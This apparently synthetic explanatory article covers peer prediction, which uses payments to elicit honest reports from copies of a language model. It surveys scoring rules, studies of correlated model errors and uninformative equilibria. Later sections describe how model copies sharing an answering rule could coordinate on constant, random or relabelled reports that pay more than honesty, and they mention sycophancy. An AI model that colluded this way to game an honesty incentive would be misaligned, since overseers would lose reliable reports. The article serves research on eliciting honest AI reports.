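# Peer prediction when the reporters share a model

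## Paying for honest reports when the truth cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of methods that use payments to encourage honest answers when the answers can't be checked. A principal (whoever asks the questions and sets the payments) puts the same question to several reporters, who may be people or machines, and pays each one according to how that reporter's answer relates to the others'. Economists developed the first version for product ratings and academic reviews. Researchers now also apply these methods to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, where the reporters are often copies of one model.

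There are several reasons why a report can't be checked against the truth. Some questions have no objective outcome, such as how good a product is. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), the paper that gave peer prediction its name, starts from questions of this kind. Sometimes only one person knows the fact, as when the owner of a dishwasher knows how often it breaks down. Some outcomes arrive too late to base payments on. Others depend on the reports themselves. If a member of an admissions committee can in effect veto a candidate, her low rating will always match the rejection that follows.

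Although a flat fee per answer gives reporters no reason to lie, it doesn't help much, because they are paid the same whether or not they read the question. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) points out that ticking (a) for every item on a questionnaire may be easier than answering it.

Suppose the principal wants to know whether a summary is faithful to a long document. The answer is yes or no, and the two are equally likely before anyone reads the texts. Each reporter reads both texts and forms a private impression, called the signal, which is right 80% of the time. Given the true answer, the reporters' errors are independent. Each reporter then submits a report, which may differ from the signal. An answering rule is a reporter's policy for turning signals into reports, and honesty is the rule of always reporting the signal.

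The beliefs that a reporter holds before seeing a signal are the prior, here 50% for yes. The beliefs that follow from updating on the signal by Bayes' rule are the posterior. A reporter with a yes signal has a posterior of 80% that the summary is faithful, and can also work out what a peer probably saw. If the summary is faithful, the peer sees yes with probability 0.8; if it isn't, the peer sees yes by mistake with probability 0.2. So the chance that the peer also saw yes is

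0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The calculation is the same when the signal is "no". Two honest reporters therefore agree in 68% of all cases, including the 4% of all cases in which both are wrong.

### Scoring a stated belief

If the truth did come out later, the principal could use a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule pays a forecaster an amount that depends on the probabilities she stated and on what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other statement earns more in expectation than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other statement earns less. The logarithmic rule, which they trace back at least to a 1952 paper by Good, is strictly proper. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes that yes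 has probability *p* and states *y*, she expects

*p* ln *y* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *y*).

The slope of this expression in *y* is *p*/*y* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *y*), which is zero only at *y* = *p*, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so stating *p* is the single best choice. Log scores are never positive, but the principal can multiply all scores by a positive constant and add another constant without changing which statement is best.

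A simple payment rule can lack this property. For example, a principal might pay a forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes the chance of yes is 68%, she expects about 0.56 from reporting 68% (0.68² + 0.32²) and 0.68 from reporting 100%, so she will report 100%. Gneiting and Raftery reject the same linear rule for forecasts of continuous quantities.

### Paying for agreement

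When there is no later outcome to check a report against, it can only be compared with other reports. In the simplest scheme, output agreement, two reporters answer the same question separately and are paid if their answers match, or paid more the closer their answers are. The classic case is the ESP game, in which two players saw the same picture, typed words for it, and scored when both had typed the same word. According to Waggoner and Chen, the game gathered labels for over a hundred million images.

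Output agreement works in the summary example. A reporter who saw yes matches an honest peer 68% of the time by saying yes and 32% of the time by saying no. But this depends on the two answers being equally likely. Miller and colleagues give an example where they are not. A product is good or bad with equal chance, and 85% of the buyers of a good one have a good experience, as do 45% of the buyers of a bad one. A buyer who had a bad experience can calculate a 0.54 probability that the next buyer had a good one. If the principal pays her for matching, she will say that her experience was good. The incentive to misreport is even stronger for someone let down by an online seller with a spotless record, though other customers would want to read her honest report.

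A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of answering rules, one for each reporter, such that no reporter can raise their expected payment, given their signal and everyone else's rule, by switching alone. The equilibrium is strict if switching would lower that payment. Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which players answer from common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. For example, a player who recognises a woodcock types "bird" if they doubt that the other player would recognise it.

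In another of their cases, players who reason about each other do worse than lose detail, and end up giving an answer that both know to be false. There are three possible states of the world, with probabilities 40%, 35% and 25%. The right answer is A in state 1 and B in states 2 and 3. The first player can tell only whether the state is 1, and the second only whether it is 3. An honest second player says B in state 3 and otherwise says A, which is then slightly more likely to be right. If the first player learns that the state is not 1, the right answer must be B, but there is a 58% chance that the state is 2, where the second player says A. So the first player says A to match. The second player, expecting this, has no reason to say B even in state 3. Both players therefore always say A, even in state 3, when both are certain that the answer is B.

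### Scoring the belief behind a report

In the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, each reporter submits only a signal. The principal uses that report to compute the posterior that an honest reporter would hold about a peer's answer, then scores it with a strictly proper scoring rule, using the peer's actual report as the outcome. Reporters don't have to state probabilities or update them themselves.

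In the summary example, a report of yes counts as the forecast "the peer will say yes with probability 0.68", and a report of no as the same forecast with 0.32. If the peer is honest, a reporter expects these log scores:

- honest report: 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.627
- opposite report: 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 = −0.898

Each report selects a forecast of the peer's signal, and the honest report selects the forecast that matches the reporter's real belief. A strictly proper rule gives that forecast the highest expected payment, provided that the peer reports their signal honestly. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium. (The name is a little loose. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) prefer "correlated equilibrium", because reporters have correlated signals but no private information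 about their own payoffs.) The proof does not rule out other equilibria, and some of them pay more while revealing nothing.

In the symmetric example the method is output agreement in disguise. A match always scores ln 0.68, or −0.386, and a mismatch ln 0.32, or −1.139, whichever answer the reporter gave. The lopsided case of the disappointed buyer brings out the difference. A buyer with a good experience puts 0.71 on the next one's being good, against 0.54 for a buyer with a bad one, so the log scores are:

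| Buyer's report | Peer reports good | Peer reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | −0.62 | −0.78 |

A report of "bad" now scores about the same whatever the peer reports, while a report of "good" can score much higher or much lower. The disappointed buyer expects −0.69 from reporting "bad" and −0.75 from reporting "good", so she tells the truth. Her honest report even scores higher when her peer disagrees with it than when the peer agrees, which could not happen under a scheme that pays for matching.

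The same scores can pay for effort. In the summary example, a reporter who skips the reading and says yes has a peer who is equally likely to say yes or no, so the reporter's expected score is −0.763. Reading and reporting honestly raises it by 0.136. If the reading costs the reporter the equivalent of a dollar, the principal has to multiply the scores by at least $7.37. At that minimum, after adding a constant so that nobody ever owes money, the contract pays a bonus of about $5.56 for a match and nothing otherwise. An honest reader expects $3.78 less the dollar of effort, a guesser expects $2.78, and any larger bonus makes reading the better choice. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the fixed cost of getting a signal, some multiple of the scores makes getting it worthwhile, as long as the peers also do the work.

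### What the guarantee rests on

Waggoner and Chen prove that a scheme that cannot verify answers must assume something about what reporters know to guarantee a strict equilibrium more informative than common knowledge. Their proof considers one well-informed reporter whose peers have seen nothing. Her peers' reports don't depend on what she saw, so a report that pays best after one of her signals pays best after all of them. The method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser avoids this limit by making five assumptions.

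1. The reporters share a prior. Before looking, they hold the same beliefs about how often each truth occurs and how reliable the signals are. Where they don't, as might happen with reviewers for a brand-new grant programme, a reporter may disagree with the posterior that the principal computes from an honest report, and may shade the report to push the principal's number towards their own.

2. Signals shift beliefs about peers. Every signal must lead to a different forecast of the peer's signal, a condition with the name stochastic relevance. In the summary example the forecasts are 0.68 and 0.32. If reporters were right only half the time, both would be 0.5 and no payment could separate honest reports from dishonest ones. Miller and colleagues show that when products differ in the experiences they produce, the condition fails only by coincidence.

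3. Given the truth, signals are independent. This is what allowed the multiplication of 0.8 by 0.8 above. Strictly speaking, the honesty proof needs only the correct probability of a peer's report given one's own, and a principal who somehow knew how the reporters' errors were linked could still compute it. But independence is also what makes agreement informative. Two reporters with identical mistakes would agree every time and still be right only 80% of the time.

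4. Each reporter chooses alone. The equilibrium rules out gains from switching by oneself and is silent about groups. Miller and colleagues concede that reporters could collude, and suggest picking each reporter's peer at random after the reports are in.

5. The principal knows the prior. Without it the principal cannot turn a report into a forecast. Miller and colleagues would estimate it from past ratings, which Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, find circular. If people rated honestly without any scheme in place, there was no problem to solve. If they didn't, their ratings can't reveal the right prior.

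The third premise also requires that a reporter have no information about what the peer will say beyond the signal the principal asked for, which Miller and colleagues discuss as a limitation. Their example is an economist on a mixed review panel who also has a sense of what computer scientists will like. If her peer is a computer scientist, she can predict the peer's report better than the principal can, and she will sometimes misreport her own view to bring the principal's forecast closer to hers. They suggest asking about enough separate dimensions that no remaining information helps predict the peer's report. This is plausible for restaurants, where food, decor and service may be enough, but it is much harder when the peer is another instance of the same model.

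Several copies of a language model, with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and answering separately, are in that position. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that some variation remains even when the software always picks the most likely candidate, because a server's changing load alters how the arithmetic rounds. The variation can be small. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to the small open model Qwen-3 8B. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and answers to two different wordings did so 17.2% of the time.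 Two independent reporters who are each right 80% of the time would differ in correctness 32% of the time. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares how people and models interpret sentences, and concludes that repeated runs of one model show noise around a single fixed judgment, whereas differences between people reflect real differences in interpretation.

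## What copies of one model have in common

Copies of a language model may share beliefs, errors, an answering rule and aims. Shared beliefs help peer prediction by supplying the common prior the theory requires. Shared errors make the reporters' signals dependent even given the truth. A shared answering rule undermines the assumption that each reporter chooses alone, and shared aims undermine the assumption that each reporter wants only its own payment.

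### Shared beliefs

Copies with the same weights and the same prompt start with the same prior, unlike the reviewers of a new grant programme. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use this in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, where they treat a batch of answers from one model as a group of respondents. Each sampled answer counts as one respondent's signal, drawn with probabilities that the weights and the prompt fix. The respondents don't know these probabilities, but they share a prior over them. The principal doesn't have to know that prior, because under the scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, each respondent also predicts how the others will answer.

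Peer prediction between copies works only if each copy is uncertain how often its model says yes. Suppose a copy's prior treats every frequency of yes, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After drawing a yes, it should expect a yes from another copy with probability 2/3, and after a no, with probability 1/3. But if the copy is already certain that the model says yes 70% of the time, it predicts 70% whatever it draws. Stochastic relevance, the requirement that signals shift beliefs about peers, then fails. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that models lack this certainty, because working out the frequencies would mean averaging over everything the model might write, which a single run can't do.

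### Shared errors, and belief versus truth

To measure shared errors, researchers typically mark each answer as right (0) or wrong (1) and calculate the correlation ρ between two reporters' marks. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both reporters err on exactly the same questions.

In the summary example, where each reporter is right 80% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are independent, two reporters who agree are wrong 5.9% of the time. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model to reasoning problems. At that correlation, two reporters who agree are wrong 16.6% of the time, not much better than the 20% for one reporter alone.

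An honest report can therefore be false, and a peer score can't correct it if all the reporters share the mistake. Suppose a summary contains an invented figure that every copy overlooks. The copies all believe the summary is faithful, as they would if the figure were genuine. If they answer by the same rules in both cases, their reports will be the same, and so will their scores, which depend only on the reports. At best, the score gives each copy a reason to report what it believes.

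That is still useful when a model's reports differ from its beliefs. A sycophantic model, for example, may give the right answer until a user disagrees and then drop it. Mytsyk and colleagues designed their reward for this problem, and they state that the probabilities in their model describe its belief, which may differ from the correct answer.

### Which independence each method needs

Shared errors make honest reports less informative, but they don't necessarily make dishonest reports pay. That depends on what the method assumes.

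In the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, a principal who assumes independence given the truth will get the forecast wrong if two copies make identical errors. A copy that saw yes can be sure that its peer did too, while the principal puts the chance at 68%. This does no harm in the summary example, where it only strengthens the case for reporting yes, or in the example of the disappointed buyer, but the general proof of honesty no longer applies.

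The Bayesian truth serum requires signals to be independent given the distribution of answers. If a model answers yes to a question 70% of the time, two copies' answers are separate draws from the same 70–30 split, whatever the right answer is, so the condition can hold even if the model is badly wrong.

Scores that compare reports across many questions don't need independence given the truth either. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, would pay each reporter according to the mutual information between their report and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one report tells about another, and is zero when the two are independent. Write X for a reporter's signal, M(X) for the report and Y for the peer's report. If M(X) is independent of Y once X is known, then

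I(M(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

so no distortion of the signal can raise the payment. The truth doesn't appear in this inequality. What matters is that the reporter's signal is the only link between the two reports. If both copies also react to something else, such as the length of the summary, the proof fails. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), work on many-question methods always assumes that a report on one question depends only on the signal for that question. The questions must also be independent draws from the same distribution.

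Shared errors can even raise these payments. In the summary example, the mutual information between two honest reports is 0.066 (in natural logarithms) when errors are independent and 0.693 when they are identical. Copies with identical errors would earn about ten times as much, though their answers are no more accurate.

### Shared answering rules and shared aims

Copies with the same weights and prompt share one rule for answering, so training that changes the weights changes the rule for all of them. Miller and colleagues propose picking peers at random as a remedy for collusion, but this doesn't help here because every possible peer follows the same rule.

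Copies can share a rule without sharing aims. Two copies may both say yes out of habit, for example, without either gaining from what the other earns. Copies with different prompts, and so different rules, might still work towards a common end. The theory assumes that each reporter maximises its own payment, and a group that cares about its total may behave differently. In the version of the truth serum that Mytsyk and colleagues use, the scores in a group sum to zero whatever anyone reports, so copies that cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer honesty.

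Errors are easier to measure than aims, because researchers can use questions with known answers.

### Repeated answers from one model

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers at a time from a medical question-answering system that ran mainly on Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed at once on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Comparing eight identical answers can't reveal whether they are wrong. Retrieving outside documents that argued against the agreed answer helped somewhat. The model then changed 14.0–26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of right ones.

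Such agreement on a wrong answer has two possible causes. The model may lean towards that answer, so that independent draws keep producing it, or the draws may be linked in some further way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). For each question, they set aside one run (a batch of sampled answers) and used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the agreement among them with the agreement in the run they had set aside, counting only runs in which the most common answer was wrong.

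In five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the leaning explained nearly all the agreement. In GPT-4.1 it explained 81–93% on graduate-level science questions and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The GPT-4.1 answers came from a different sampling set-up, so its lower figures may have little to do with the model. Mytsyk and colleagues assume that answers are separate draws from a fixed distribution that may itself be wrong, and the open-weight results come close to this.

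If that is right, extra samples mostly show more precisely which way the model leans. The results in *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) fit this. Across five benchmarks, polling a model's answers was not consistently more accurate than taking a single answer, even at 25 times the cost.

### Errors shared by different models

Different models also share many errors, which limits the benefit of using them in place of copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, averaged across pairs, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong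 options at random. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, made the same choice 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

The rate of shared errors can be higher still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

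In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result.

The figure overstates how much the models share errors of judgment. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a surprising outcome counts as an error for everyone. Two ideal forecasters who gave 50% for every toss of a fair coin would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, all three models did share a bias, overestimating the chance of yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

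### The effective number of reporters

Suppose that *n* reporters have errors with the same variance σ², and that the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. A panel of independent reporters would have the same variance if its size were

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of reporters. For Spiro's three models it is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. The formula covers only random scatter, and averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all reporters share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

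Hossain and colleagues had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. They also tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. These three were right 92% of the time on average on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

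*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Having the models reason step by step raised the average correlation between models from 0.39 to 0.46.

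Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7. Kohli puts the effective number for panels of ten people at 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, though these panels were simulated by drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers.

| Panel | Measured by | Size | Average error correlation | Effective number |
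|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters from three companies | Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Strong judges from three companies | Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Strong judges from Google | Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Judges from seven companies | Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open-weight judges | Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Strong and small judges together | Hossain and colleagues | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

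It is unclear how much using models from different companies reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong option. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average error correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

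The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both err. A judge comparing two responses has only one wrong option, so Hossain and colleagues could measure only whether judges err on the same items. The effect of sharing a company was also small in some of the earlier data. On Helm, sharing a company raised the matching rate by about 2 percentage points, while the rate was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the two effects were closer, at 6.6 points for company and 5 for accuracy.

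Varying capability looks more useful. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a strong judge and a small open-weight one averaged only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies.

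### When agreement between models helps

Correlated errors do less harm when the wrong answers differ. Liu had the model Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On the 2024 AIME, the model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies was right 56.7% of the time, the highest accuracy possible with those solutions. That test had only 30 problems, but accuracy also rose on 674 olympiad problems, from 65.4% to 72.6%.

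Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The correlation was 0.47 between models from different families, against 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. By the formula above, this raises the effective number for a panel of four only from 1.3 to 1.7. Error correlation measures whether two models fail on the same problem, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Models that fail on the same competition mathematics problem usually give different wrong answers, so a wrong answer seldom wins the vote. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3.0% of the graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary is faithful, has only one wrong answer, so all the models that get it wrong agree. Liu also notes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member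 of a very uneven panel, although a principal without an answer key may not know which member that is.

Combining models has improved forecasts as well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a small neural network and a logistic regression to combine several models' forecasts. On 94 questions whose outcomes came after the models' training, both had lower squared errors than any individual model. They improved on the individual models by using differences in the models' patterns of error, rather than by giving the best models the most weight. A prediction market still beat every individual model, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, even using the market's price at each model's training cutoff. Fitting such a combination also requires questions with known outcomes, which a principal who needs peer prediction may not have.

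## Equilibria in which reports carry no information

In an uninformative equilibrium, nobody's report depends on their signal, so the principal learns nothing from the reports. In the summary example, one such equilibrium is for every reporter to say yes every time.

Under output agreement, reporters who always say yes match every time and score 1, while honest reporters score 0.68 on average. Under the log score of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, reporters who always say yes score ln 0.68, or −0.386, while honest reporters average −0.627. A reporter who deviates alone scores lower. If a reporter reads the texts, notices an invented figure and reports no, the peer still says yes, so the reporter scores 0 instead of 1 under output agreement and −1.139 instead of −0.386 under the log score.

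Larger payments make this problem worse. Under the contract with a $5.56 bonus for a match, an honest reader nets $2.78 after a dollar's worth of effort, while reporters who always say yes each collect the full $5.56 without doing any work. The gap is a dollar plus 32% of the bonus, so it widens as the bonus grows.

Other scoring rules have the same problem. Jurca and Faltings (2005), in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, give an example with a different strictly proper rule. A customer who has had good service expects 0.79 from an honest report if the others are honest too, but each customer earns 0.95 if everyone always reports good service. They suggest that a similar pattern might explain why 99.1% of feedback on eBay was positive at the time, since buyers who complained risked a bad review in return.

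### Why they are hard to avoid

Waggoner and Chen prove that nearly every scheme without verification has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone else ignores their signals, a reporter has no reason to use their own. The reporters are then playing an ordinary game in which each picks an answer. Any equilibrium of that game is an uninformative equilibrium of the original, and a game with finitely many players and answers always has at least one. The equilibrium may involve answering at random and need not pay well, since two reporters who each toss a fair coin match only half the time.

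When two reporters answer one yes-or-no question and report only their answers, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty. Jurca and Faltings, in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), trace this result to their 2005 work. For honesty to be a strict equilibrium, the answer that matches a reporter's signal must pay better than the other answer. The signal matters only because a yes signal makes a yes from the peer more likely. So yes must be the better reply to a peer who says yes, and no the better reply to a peer who says no, which makes "always yes" and "always no" both equilibria. Honest reporters sometimes match on yes, sometimes match on no and sometimes disagree, in which case each earns less than they would have by matching the other. Their average pay is therefore lower than the pay for the better of the two matches, which reporters earn every time if they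 always give that answer.

Only one of the constant answers has to score higher than honest reporting. In the example of the disappointed buyer, honest reports score −0.63 on average, while buyers who always report a good experience score −0.34 and those who always report a bad one score −0.78.

### Relabellings

A relabelling is an answering rule that swaps the answers consistently. If every reporter in the summary example says the opposite of what they saw, two reports still match 68% of the time and the average log score is still −0.627. This is also an equilibrium, because a reporter who saw yes now expects the peer to say no. The reports carry as much information as honest ones, but a principal who takes them at face value will be wrong 80% of the time. Because yes and no are equally common here, the swapped reports have the same pattern as honest ones, and any score that uses only the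 answers will have the same average for both.

A principal who knows that one answer is more common can sometimes distinguish truthful reports from swapped ones. In the example of the disappointed buyer, 65% of experiences are good. If all buyers swapped their reports, their average log score would fall from −0.63 to −0.76, and a buyer could gain by not swapping.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that no general remedy exists without such knowledge. Compare a market in which 65% of experiences are good with one in which 65% are bad. Honest reports from the good market look like swapped reports from the bad one, and vice versa. A principal who can't tell the markets apart must use the same payments in both, so if honesty pays more than swapping in one market, it pays less in the other.

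At best, such a principal can use a score that pays the same for honesty as for relabelling, and less for everything else. Kong and Schoenebeck still consider this a strong guarantee, because relabelling is unnatural, takes as much effort as honesty, and is risky if the other reporters don't relabel too. Copies with a shared rule don't face that risk. But if relabelling pays no more than honesty, the payments don't push copies towards it.

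### What people did

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people find uninformative equilibria in practice. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 1,988 people played 861 games based on a Halloween story. In the story, children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type has 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other has 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each player privately receives one candy and then says which kind it is. The instructions made clear that players could claim either kind.

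In four versions of the game, groups of three or four people played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The researchers inferred each player's answering rule from the candies and claims, using a statistical model in which the rule could change between rounds.

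| Version | Pay if all say M&M's | Pay if all say gummy bears | Expected pay if all are honest | Games that ended with one constant answer | Games that ended honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three players) | $1.50 | $1.20 | $0.91 | about 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| 2 (three players) | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 (four players) | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.90 | not an equilibrium | none |
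| 4 (four players) | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

Versions 3 and 4 used payments that Jurca and Faltings had designed to discourage constant answers. Players earned the most when they agreed with all but one of the others. These payments did discourage constant answers, but they didn't make the players honest. In version 3, more than half of the players answered almost at random.

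In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm where honest reporting takes no more effort than strategic reporting. They point out that their players saw the candy without effort, so the experiment gives little evidence about tasks where honest answers take work. The flat-pay players also saw no one else's claims, so pay may not explain the whole difference in honesty.

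Other experiments were more encouraging. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) list three studies in which people reported honestly. In one, by John and colleagues (2012), psychologists answered an anonymous survey about questionable research practices, and more of them admitted to these when the Bayesian truth serum set the incentives. That suggests greater honesty, although nobody could check the admissions. Another, by Faltings and colleagues (2014), offered many possible answers, and Shnayder and colleagues note that this makes it harder to coordinate on one. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) also found that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on an online polling platform.

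*Trick or Treat* made coordination easy by giving participants two possible answers, showing them the payment table on screen and keeping their partners the same in every round. Copies of a model in training are in a similar position because they answer repeatedly alongside partners that follow the same rule.

### One rule for every reporter

Write u(F, G) for the average pay of a reporter who uses answering rule F when the peer uses rule G, and H for honesty. Honesty is an equilibrium if

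u(H, H) ≥ u(F, H) for every rule F.

This asks whether one reporter would gain by changing alone. But training or a new shared prompt changes every copy at once, so the relevant comparison is between rules that everyone uses:

u(H, H) ≥ u(F, F) for every rule F.

In the summary example, output agreement passes the equilibrium test, because always saying yes against an honest peer earns 0.5 instead of 0.68. It fails the test for shared rules, because two copies that always say yes earn 1.

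Jurca and Faltings discuss a more extreme case, in which one owner controls all the reporters and cares only about their total pay. They consider honesty impossible to enforce in this case, because the owner will submit whatever combination of reports pays most. Copies that answer separately have less freedom, because they can't assign each copy a different role.

Even so, a principal who scores one question at a time can't reward honesty more than every shared rule. Suppose that reporters' signals are independent given the truth. If honest reporters earn more on average when the summary is faithful than when it isn't, they could skip the reading and each say yes at random 80% of the time, as honest readers of a faithful summary do. They would then earn the higher average whether or not the summary is faithful. If honest reporters earn the same in both cases, random reporting earns as much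 as honesty. With output agreement, for example, two copies that each say yes at random 80% of the time match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

In version 4 of *Trick or Treat*, constant answers pay badly, but players who ignored their candy and said M&M's with 70% probability would expect about $0.60 each, against $0.50 for honesty. This is not an equilibrium, because a single player would do better by switching to always saying M&M's. Ruling out bad equilibria therefore doesn't rule out every shared rule that pays more than honesty.

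Scoring several questions together can help avoid these equilibria. The true answer varies from one question to the next, and copies that ignore the texts can't track it unless they coordinate on some visible feature of each question.

### Stronger kinds of truthfulness

Several properties go beyond honesty as an equilibrium. The definitions of informed and strong truthfulness come from Shnayder and colleagues.

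| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Honesty is a strict equilibrium | A reporter whose peer is honest earns less under any rule other than honesty |
| Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium | Honesty pays more than every other equilibrium, usually with an exception for relabellings |
| Informed truthfulness | No pair of rules pays more than honesty, and a pair pays strictly less if either rule ignores the signal |
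| Strong truthfulness | Every pair of rules pays strictly less than honesty, unless both reporters use the same relabelling |

A mechanism can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium with a single question. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) does this for questions with two possible answers, partly through its choice of scoring rule. Kong and Schoenebeck's "disagreement mechanism" works without knowledge of the prior. Each reporter gives an answer and a prediction of the others' answers, and gains by agreeing with the others, while the group gains from disagreement. Reporters who know one another's rules use that knowledge to agree, which lowers the group's pay. Honesty therefore pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same rule, apart from those that only relabel the answers.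 But both results compare honesty only with other equilibria, and a shared rule produced by training need not be an equilibrium.

Informed and strong truthfulness both compare honesty with every pair of rules, including pairs in which both reporters use the same rule. They differ in which pairs may pay as much as honesty. Suppose that copies grade essays from one to five, and agree to report a one whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two. Strong truthfulness requires this to pay less than honest grading. Informed truthfulness allows it to pay the same, so the principal could lose the distinction between ones and twos. Either property stops copies from gaining by skipping the reading, as long as their signals are their only information.

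### Starting from an honest model

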